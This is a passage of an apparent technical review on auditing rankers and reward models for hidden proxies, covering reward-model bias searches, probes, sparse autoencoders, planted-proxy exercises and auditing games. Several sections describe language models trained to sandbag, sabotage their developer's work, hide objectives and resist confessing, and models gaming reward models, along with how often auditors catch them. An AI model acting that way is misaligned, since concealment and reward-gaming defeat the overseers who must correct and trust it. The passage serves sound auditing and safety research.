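The fourth step removes explanations that sound plausible but don't match the reward model's behaviour. Such explanations are common. On 300 new pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX, only 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both edits. The figure was 21% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes, and 48% for the best version of RewardExplainer. On the other two reward models in the study, the best versions of RewardExplainer reached 41% and 45%.

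A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and the test has no control edits for comparison. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass both checks by chance. RewardExplainer's reasons pass more often than that, but a reviewer should rerun the interesting ones on many items before believing them.

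One published example shows what a good lead looks like. The prompt asks for the value of v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer works through the problem in steps and gets 24, and the other just states 4. Both are wrong, but the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4. RewardExplainer produced the hypothesis that the step-by-step explanation raised the score. Removing the steps lowered the first answer's score by 3.6, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. Showing the steps is usually a good sign in mathematics, but here it raised the scores of wrong answers.

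He and colleagues looked for biases using 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining reasons into six mechanisms. The researchers illustrate each mechanism by changing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | Change to the sentence |
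|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Gives the same figure again in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the earlier accuracy of 68% from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Brings in precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
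| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims roughly 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

Some of these six proxies had probably been named before. The prompt for the first step listed shortcuts for GPT-4o to consider, such as unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence, and at least three of the six closely match them. Some of the training pairs also came from collections about known ways to fool reward models. Scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are better evidence that the method can find something new.

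Requiring that humans disagreed with the reward model quickly discards legitimate reasons for its preferences, but it also hides any bias that the human judges share. If people also prefer polished wording to a plainer answer that is just as good, they agree with the reward model and the filter drops the pair. A reviewer who suspects that the labels are biased would need a different filter.

He and colleagues also tested whether training against the mechanisms helps. They took pairs of answers with a human preference and had GPT-4o add one of the mechanisms to the rejected answer without improving its content. They trained each reward model to keep preferring the other answer, using an equal mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same total amount of ordinary data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two benchmarks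 test resistance to superficial features, and the third tests general ability.

| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, against the mechanisms | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
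| RM-Mistral-7B, against the mechanisms | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, against the mechanisms | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.5 points on RewardHackBench, but extra training on ordinary data would have produced 6.0 of them. On JudgeBiasBench, most of its gain does seem to come from the mechanisms. Skywork, initially the best of the three, hardly improved. So the mechanisms were real enough to help two of the three reward models.

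The same approach might work for a search engine. A language model could read a query and two documents and suggest why one ranked higher. Edits in both directions could then test the suggestion.

### What a model knows and what it uses

Testers with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from them. If h is the list of activations for an item, the probe estimates

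P(item has the property) = σ(p · h + b)

where σ is the function from the reward model's formula in the first section, and p and b are learned from labelled examples. If the probe predicts well on new items, the model's activations contain the information.

As with the classifiers that predicted gender from a ranker's inputs, that doesn't mean the score depends on it. Suppose a ranker's last layer has just two activations, h₁ for relevance and h₂, which is 1 if a page carries advertisements and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

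s = 2h₁ + c·h₂

A probe can read the advertisements perfectly from h₂ whatever the value of c, but they affect the ranking when c is 0.5 and not when c is 0. More generally, if the score is w · h, adding d to the activations h changes the score by w · d, which is zero when w and d are at right angles.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looks for a way to tell the two cases apart. The study trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews by sentiment, and planted one of two shortcuts in 99% of the training examples. In one version, negative reviews were all in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh then trained one probe for sentiment and another for the shortcut,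 and measured how closely their directions aligned:

alignment = |cos(p_sentiment, p_shortcut)|

After training with the capitals, Llama's accuracy on reviews without them was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training on clean data. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. In a related experiment with more training data, the alignment between the shortcut's direction and the task's direction was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. With the speaker labels, the alignment was below 0.01 in both models, though the probes could still read the labels easily, and Gemma still reached 84.2% accuracy without them. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's, and that being easy to read is not enough to make it harmful.

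This fits Gemma better than Llama. With the speaker labels, Llama's accuracy was still about 30 points lower on reviews without the shortcut than on reviews with it. That gap is twice the one for word overlap between sentences, a third shortcut whose alignment was higher. A low alignment therefore doesn't rule out a suspected proxy. It is safer to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the score moves, as Karvonen and Marks did for race in hiring decisions.

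A probe also needs labelled examples of a property, so it can't find a property that nobody has named. It is mainly useful for sorting a long list of guesses, because once the activations are stored, testing another property takes little more than another set of labels.

### Splitting the activations into readable parts

A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties without labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many possible parts, of which only a few are active at a time:

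z = TopK(W·h + b)

ĥ = V·z

Here W, b and V are learned, TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The parts in z tend to be easier to interpret than single activations, which often respond to several unrelated things. The tester reads the items in which a part is most active and tries to say what they have in common, such as "pages with a recipe" or "apologetic answers". The tester may not be able to tell.

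In many reward models, the final score is a weighted sum of the last activations, w · h plus a constant. Replacing h with its reconstruction gives

score ≈ Σₖ zₖ (w · vₖ) + constant

where vₖ is the k-th column of V. Each part therefore has its own weight, w · vₖ, and the tester can start with those that contribute most to the difference between two answers. For a dense retriever that scores documents by the product of two vectors, the query vector takes the place of w, so a part can matter a lot for one query and not at all for another. The sum only approximates the score, and a proxy could sit in whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

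Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, apply a network of this type to five reward models. They point out that a sparse decomposition doesn't show which part represents which property, so they choose properties in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and train one part to track each. This makes the search less open-ended. Given a new dataset, the method ranks these properties by their influence on the scores and reduces the reward model's dependence on the top ones. It doesn't need data on which answers people preferred.

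The edits helped most on a test in which style conflicts with human preference, where they raised average accuracy by 18.0 points. RM-Mistral-7B went from 20.3% to 56.1%, slightly better than chance. The method is useful for someone who has a list of suspected proxies and wants to know which ones matter in a particular dataset, but it won't find new ones. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system, SARM, that uses sparse features to explain reward models' decisions, which is closer to an open search.

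### Neglected systems

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in generative models and neglects the systems around them. They would start red teaming before there is a model to test and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. At the beginning, the team would ask whether the project needs AI and what it must never do.

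This criticism applies especially to rankers. The worst fault in the health-care score from the second section was the decision to train it on cost, and a sceptical doctor could have objected to that before anyone wrote any code.

Red teaming can reassure people without finding much. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that companies often advertise that their new products have been red-teamed. A reviewer who hears this about a ranker should ask who tested it, for how long, and whether the testers could see the scores.

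Even work on search tends to test the language model instead of the ranker. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests agents that search the web and answer from what they find. The models could recognise some unreliable websites when asked to, but still relied on them when answering questions. This is a fault in how the models use search results, and the test reveals little about why a search engine would rank such sites highly.

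Published red-teaming exercises that look for proxy features in a recommender are hard to find. The red teaming of recommenders that Hu et al. (2026) describe is about security. They write that recent work increasingly targets recommenders built from AI agents, and describe an attack in which one agent extracts private information from another's memory. Some of the closest cases to a search for proxies come from ordinary users, such as the advertisers on Yelp and the hotel reviewers on Booking.com whose suspicions *Everyday algorithm auditing* describes, but the companies had already released those systems.

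## Measuring how many proxies the tests miss

When a review of a ranker finds no proxies, either the ranker has none or the tests missed them. A team can measure how many its tests miss by planting proxies in its own ranker, running its usual review with the same reviewers and deadlines, and counting how many planted proxies the reviewers find. Adebayo and colleagues used the same method with tagged X-rays and image classifiers.

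### Planting the proxies

Someone who will not take part in the review has to plant the proxies. In a hiring ranker, they might take some rejected applicants who list rowing as a hobby, relabel them as hired, and retrain the ranker. The exercise has six steps.

1. Choose about twenty proxies and train one copy of the ranker with each.
2. Train about twenty clean copies on the same amount of extra data, with nothing planted.
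3. Edit some inputs to confirm that each altered copy really uses its proxy.
4. Shuffle the copies and give them to the reviewers, with the tools and time they would have before a real release.
5. Ask the reviewers to say, for each copy, whether they found a proxy and what it is.
6. Count the planted proxies they named and the clean copies on which they raised an alarm.

The proxies should differ in kind, because reviewers may be good at spotting only one kind. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge with four injected biases, towards particular words, particular layouts, phrases of blessing and self-praise. Only the last two relate to what an answer means.

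Some proxies probably affect scores only for certain queries. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. Putting an answer into list form raised its score by 2.30 on average when the user wanted a how-to guide, but by only 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts. Someone who tested only the broad mix would have concluded that list formatting had almost no effect on the score.

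Strength and frequency matter too. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read answers with their scores and suggest what the reward model likes. To see what this step misses, they planted three biases without any training, by changing the reward model's output:

planted score = s(x) + b (if x has the property) + random noise

The three properties were an opening like "Sure", section headers, and lists. The language model could suggest the right property even when b was small compared with the noise. But headers and lists are among the first things anyone would guess, so a fair test also needs proxies that are hard to guess.

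The language model did best when some answers had the property and others did not. If a share p of answers has the property, two random answers differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% but only 2% when p is 1%. Each of the model's success rates came from ten trials, so the exact figures mean little, and even ten successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 72%.

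Changing the output directly takes almost no effort, so a team could plant hundreds of proxies this way. Reviewers who see only inputs and scores can't tell these proxies from learned ones. However, the ranker's activations stay the same, so tools that read activations would have nothing to find. To test those tools, the team has to train the proxy into the model, and the result then depends on the training method.

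Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it found the quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating an altered model's outputs, and 10.8% for models whose quirk came from changes to their original preference data instead of extra training afterwards.

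Brief extra training is the easiest way to plant a proxy, but it probably makes such tools look better than they are, so it is worth planting some proxies in the original training data. Edits and attributions should depend less on the planting method because they respond to the ranker's outputs, but this is a guess. Szablewski and colleagues tested neither edits nor attributions, and their models were not rankers.

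### Keeping the reviewers blind

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets strict rules for a similar exercise with language models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The testers did not know which models the other team had altered, or how. They were not allowed to try to identify the original model behind each one, or to compare the suspect models with each other. The rule against comparison matters for rankers too. A reviewer with forty copies of the same ranker could compare them and look for one that differs, but before a real release the reviewer has only one ranker to examine.

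Two of the five models in that exercise were underperforming and three were benign. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers classified one of the five correctly.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports another blind test, with better results. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, its developer, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations in which a model might misbehave, and a human reviewer used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44%.

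On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but its overall report and average scores did not reflect this, because many of the other conversations also contained some bad behaviour. Reviewers of a ranker should therefore read the most extreme lists as well as the summary.

The benign versions had also gone through extra training, and they behaved worse than the Claude that Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the benign versions had behaved as well as the released model, the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot. Clean copies of a ranker therefore need as much retraining as the altered ones, because otherwise reviewers may detect the retraining instead of the proxy.

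A "clean" copy has no planted proxies, but it may still have proxies inherited from the original ranker. If the original favours long pages, every copy probably does too, and a reviewer who reports this on a clean copy has found a real proxy. The organisers should test each report with edits before counting it as a false alarm.

### What the counts mean

Suppose the reviewers find 14 of the 20 planted proxies and raise false alarms on 4 of the 20 clean copies. The detection rate is 70% and the false alarm rate 20%, but with so few copies both are rough. A common 95% interval for a rate p measured on n copies is the Wilson interval:

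[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives about 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20, and about 8% to 42% for 4 out of 20. To estimate a detection rate of 70% to within ten points, the team would need about 80 altered copies.

It also helps to break the result down by proxy strength. If the 14 proxies found were all ten strong ones and four of the ten weak ones, finding nothing in a review is good evidence against a strong proxy but little evidence against weak ones.

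The same rates mean different things depending on what the test is judging. Suppose a test judges features one at a time, and 5 of a ranker's 100 features are real proxies. On average it flags

5 × 0.7 = 3.5 real proxies and 95 × 0.2 = 19 harmless features

so only about 16% of its flags are right. This is tolerable if a second test follows. If edits then confirm 90% of the real proxies and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless features, about 3.2 real proxies and 1 harmless feature remain, and 77% of the flags are right. The 1.5 proxies that the first test missed stay missed.

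For a whole ranker, the question is how likely it is to have a proxy after a review finds nothing. If the chance was even beforehand, then

P(proxy | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

The review cuts the chance from 50% to 27%, which is useful but not enough to clear the ranker. Using the best and worst ends of the two intervals gives a range of 14% to 47%. The 50% starting point may also be too low for a ranker trained on clicks or past hiring decisions. If the chance started at 90%, the same clean result would lower it only to 77%.

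All this assumes that planted proxies are as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and other teams look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. The organisers trained a language model on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model would recommend films for no reason or write numbers with needless decimal places.

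*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The fourth failed, even though teams spent tens of hours on the task. Since all four looked for the same objective, this result shows that teams differ in whether they find it, but not how many different objectives a team would find.

The game and its successors suggest that the investigator's access to the model matters a lot. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator won the same game 13% of the time. The investigator tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. A reviewer of a vendor's ranker often has no access to either kind of tool.

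Prompts alone did worse in the replication, which used a different language model. Marks and colleagues had found two prompting tricks that got the original model to reveal information about the biases, one in 1.2% of samples and the other in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero. The replication also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but nobody ran a new game to test whether it would have helped a team.

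Anthropic also tested agents on easier tasks. In 88% of runs, an agent given a description of a behaviour built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Without a description, the agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and a human had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them. The 95% interval for 7 out of 10 is 40% to 89%, so the true success rates may not differ. But the results fit the pattern in earlier sections, where testing for a suspected proxy was easier than finding an unknown one.

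These games concern language models, and there are two reasons not to apply their detection rates to rankers. A ranker can't give misleading answers about its proxies, which should make it easier to examine. But a language model may also disclose its proxies or write something that hints at them, and a ranker that outputs only a score can't.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, replaces the single hidden objective with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model in one of two ways not to admit its behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

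An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing raw text, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Chat, and generating the user's next message, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
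| Chat, and choosing how an answer starts, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all "black-box", meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. The second model improved the results by writing up to 100 varied inputs at once and returning them with the answers. When an agent had to write its own inputs for continuing text, it never used the technique in two-thirds of runs.

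Extra information sometimes did harm. Agents that read the red-teaming summaries probed the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those probes to test ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Five tools for reading or changing activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but did three to four points worse than ordinary chat on models given the stronger training. A team that planted proxies in only one way could easily overestimate its detection rate by a factor of two.

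Agents also overlooked evidence they had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

AuditBench can't be used to measure how often the tools raise false alarms, because it has no clean models and allows ten guesses. Its best tools also don't work on most rankers, because most rankers can't continue a text. The most useful idea for rankers is probably using a second model to write the tests. A reviewer could have a language model write hundreds of varied queries and items, run them all through the ranker, and look through the scores, though nobody seems to have tested whether this finds more planted proxies.

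### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that arose by themselves. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers from a language model to the same prompt, usually one written by a real user. Claude Opus 4.6 then flags unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

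The measured effects of these edits are known answers against which other tools can be tested. A second agent reads the conversation and a description of an edit, then estimates the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

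The agent could also consult one of three tools for reading activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of them helped on 1,294 edits for Gemma. The AUC changed by −0.005 with either the oracle or the sparse autoencoder and by −0.012 with the natural-language autoencoder, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help for a second target model or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

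All three tools had been useful in earlier games with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the clue appears. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, which is suspicious. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the input. "Max" and "min", for example, appear in the activations because they are in the prompt, whether or not they cause the mistake. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

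A ranker could show the same difference between planted preferences and those it learns by itself. A planted preference for rowing might leave traces even when the ranker reads an application that doesn't mention sport. If the ranker has learned by itself to favour long pages, a tool will show that a long page is long, but it would show the same in a ranker that ignores length, so this result doesn't reveal the preference.

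The two benchmarks also test different tasks. The task in AuditBench is to find what is strange about a model, while the task in CHIVE is to determine whether a given suspected cause is the actual one. A tool could help with the first task and not the second.

CHIVE's benchmark favours experiment over reading because it defines the right answer as the result of an edit. Reading therefore can't beat experiment on this benchmark, and it can't reveal cases where edits mislead. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid the agents from changing anything, since running the edit would give them the answer. They also removed edits that changed several things at once or gave different results when repeated, though keeping them didn't change the conclusion. Some causes, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, don't correspond to any clean edit, and activations might still be the best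 evidence for those.

A clean edit is possible for most suspected proxies in a ranker, and running one is cheaper than debating what the activations mean. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

Reading activations may still be good for suggesting causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. Each model named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that such tools add little once someone has noticed and described a behaviour, although with a ranker, noticing that something is wrong is often the hard part.

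Comparing a model with an earlier version may help find proxies that the tests miss. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results when they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores that two versions of a language model gave to each possible next word on ordinary text. In a model with injected biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, without anyone guessing what to look for. A developer could likewise score a large set of items with the new ranker and the one it replaces, and study the items that rose or fell most. This would find only new proxies, because any that both versions share would cancel out.

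### How the methods compare

The closest evidence on rankers comes from reward models. Wang and colleagues' full search on Skywork-V2-8B produced 17 suspected biases, which they tested on new prompts, using three different language models to make the edits. The reward model significantly preferred answers with the property for 13 of the 17. For 10 of those 13, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, significantly preferred the answers without it. One of the 10 was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. Few people would have thought to test for this, but the search reached it by trying variations on a typo in one sampled answer. Because these biases were not planted, nobody knows how many others the search missed. Nor does anyone know how many mechanisms He and colleagues missed when they found six with RewardExplainer.

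*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how edits can expose a bias in one model but fail to predict which answers other models will favor. One reward model in the study had learned to prefer answers containing the keyword "AI". In 1,000 pairs of similar answers with and without the keyword, it preferred the one with the keyword 76.9% of the time, so the test exposed the bias. Four other reward models passed the test. But when choosing among several answers from a language model, they too gave higher scores to answers with the bias. Perhaps those answers were better in other ways. If so, the edits correctly showed that these four models did not favor the keyword itself, but a developer who relied on them would still have been surprised by what the system selected.

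No published study seems to have compared attribution, edits and red teaming on the same ranker with the same planted proxies. The evidence in the table comes from different systems and tasks, so it can't show which method would find the most proxies in a ranker.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual tests | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a suspect beforehand? | Not to compute, but the reader has to recognise the proxy | Yes | No |
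| Best evidence with a known answer | RankingSHAP exposed both university biases in a hiring model | Edits exposed a learned preference for the keyword "AI" | An AI agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours; three of four human teams found a hidden objective |
| System tested | A small hand-written ranker; for unsuspected proxies, mostly image classifiers | A reward model | Language models, not rankers |
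| Evidence on rankers without a known answer | Race and sex in two learned rankers of job applicants | Length, position and wording in dense retrievers | Triple spaces and other biases in a reward model |
| Main way of failing | Gives similar results for models that use a feature and models that ignore it | Misses properties that nobody thought to edit, or that act only together | Misses whatever the testers don't notice, and produces false leads |
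| Direct comparison with the other two on one ranker | None | None | None |

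## Deciding whether to release the ranker

Once edits confirm that a ranker uses a suspected proxy, the developer must decide whether the feature belongs in the ranking and how much harm it does. The developer can then remove the proxy, limit its influence or accept it. The developer must test again after any repair, because a repair can make the ranker rely more on another proxy. Some problems appear only with real users.

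### Judging a confirmed proxy

The developer can decide the easy cases by checking the list, written before testing, of features that ought to matter. The harder cases are features with both a proper and an improper use. For example, a hiring model may need an applicant's university to convert grades. The developer can often separate the two uses, in this case by converting all grades to one scale beforehand and hiding the university from the ranker.

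Engineers can work out how much accuracy the ranker would lose without the feature, but they shouldn't make the decision alone, because they measure accuracy against a label that may itself be flawed. It makes sense to involve someone who knows the work, such as a recruiter for a hiring tool or a doctor for a health-care score. If the feature stands in for a protected attribute, the developer also needs a lawyer, because using it can be unlawful even if it improves accuracy.

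The edit tests provide most of what is needed to estimate the harm:

people affected = number ranked × share with the property × share of those whom the proxy pushes below the cut-off

Suppose a ranker sorts 20,000 job applications a month, 3% of the applicants have the property, and removing it moves 12% of those applicants into the group that employers read. Then the proxy keeps employers from reading 20,000 × 0.03 × 0.12 = 72 applications a month. Few applicants overall are affected, but 72 is a large share of the 600 who have the property. That might justify delaying the release, even if misplacing 72 video clips a month might not.

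A developer can remove a proxy by changing the label, deleting the feature and its stand-ins, or retraining on examples in which the feature no longer predicts the label. To limit a proxy's influence, the developer usually adjusts the score, as He and colleagues did when they averaged out video length. Accepting the proxy is reasonable if the harm is minor or every repair makes the ranking worse, but the developer should record the reasons and keep measuring the effect.

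### Corrections that go too far

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three ways to correct a reward model without retraining it:

- The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points for every character in an answer.
- The regression method estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that part.
- Their own method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with five style features, including length and bold text, and fixes them at their median values.

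The table shows the percentage accuracy of the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench. The answer with the more elaborate style is the better one in the easy pairs and the worse one in the hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

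The regression reversed the bias. FsfairX had been 39 points more accurate when the better answer was elaborate, and afterwards it was 20 points more accurate when the better answer was plain. Overall accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the reversal.

Shinoda and colleagues say that their own method avoids this trade-off, but on FsfairX it hardly changed the results. On a smaller reward model, it gained 1.9 points on the hard pairs and lost 0.5 on the easy ones. The correction did seem to help when they used FsfairX to choose training data for a version of Llama 3. The trained model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 51.2% of the time, compared with 49.7% without the correction and 46.9% with the length penalty.

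All three corrections require the developer to name the proxy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by retraining the reward model with its activations split into two parts, only one of which feeds the score. A second scorer predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, it isn't obvious why the method should separate spurious features from proper ones. If longer answers tend to win in the training data, length helps to predict preferences, so training may put it in the part that feeds the score.

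### How a fix can move the bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that correcting one bias can make a language model exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to get high scores from a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length:

corrected score = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. The table compares λ = 0 (no penalty) with λ = 8 (the strongest penalty).

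| Measurement | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the errors, since the penalty could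 have caused both. It also used only one small language model and one reward model.

They classify fixes by what happens after a language model has trained against the corrected score:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

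They prove that scores on a fixed test set can't always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. A simple case shows why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features are normally distributed in the language model's answers before training. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If w is the weight on length, removing it changes the average confidence after training by

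change in confidence = −w × Cov(confidence, length) / β

With w = 1 and β = 1, confidence rises by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5 and doesn't change if it is 0. The covariance comes from the language model's answers, not from the test set, so two developers could apply the same fix to the same reward model, get the same test scores, and end up with different results.

A search engine probably faces a similar problem, even though it doesn't train a language model, because it shows the top few of many candidates, and these can differ a lot from the average item in a test set. Lamparth and colleagues found failures of this kind when they used corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. They applied the regression on length to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but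 that figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and the accuracy of one model's chosen answers fell by 3.6 points. Only differences between candidates for the same query affect a ranking, so the pooled correlation was the wrong thing to check.

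Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve showed an improvement after optimisation but did not adequately check whether other spurious features had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure true quality after optimisation.

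### Tests to rerun after a fix

A developer who has repaired a ranker should repeat these tests:

- The edit test that confirmed the proxy, for each kind of query, to see whether the bias has gone, remained or reversed.
- The edit tests for all other suspected proxies, including those that had no effect before. Features that correlate with the repaired one should come first.
- The check against a second measure of the outcome, such as a viewer survey, using the items that the repaired ranker puts at the top.
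- The comparisons between protected groups.
- A short open-ended search through the items that moved most between the old and new versions.

For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend testing each fix with two or more different language models, either by choosing the best of several answers or through a short training run. They studied 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. One reason to track sycophancy is therefore that a length penalty could reward flattery, although the penalty didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

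Passing all these tests shows only that the bias has not moved to any of the measured features. A repair could still have shifted it to one that nobody measured.

### What offline tests cannot show

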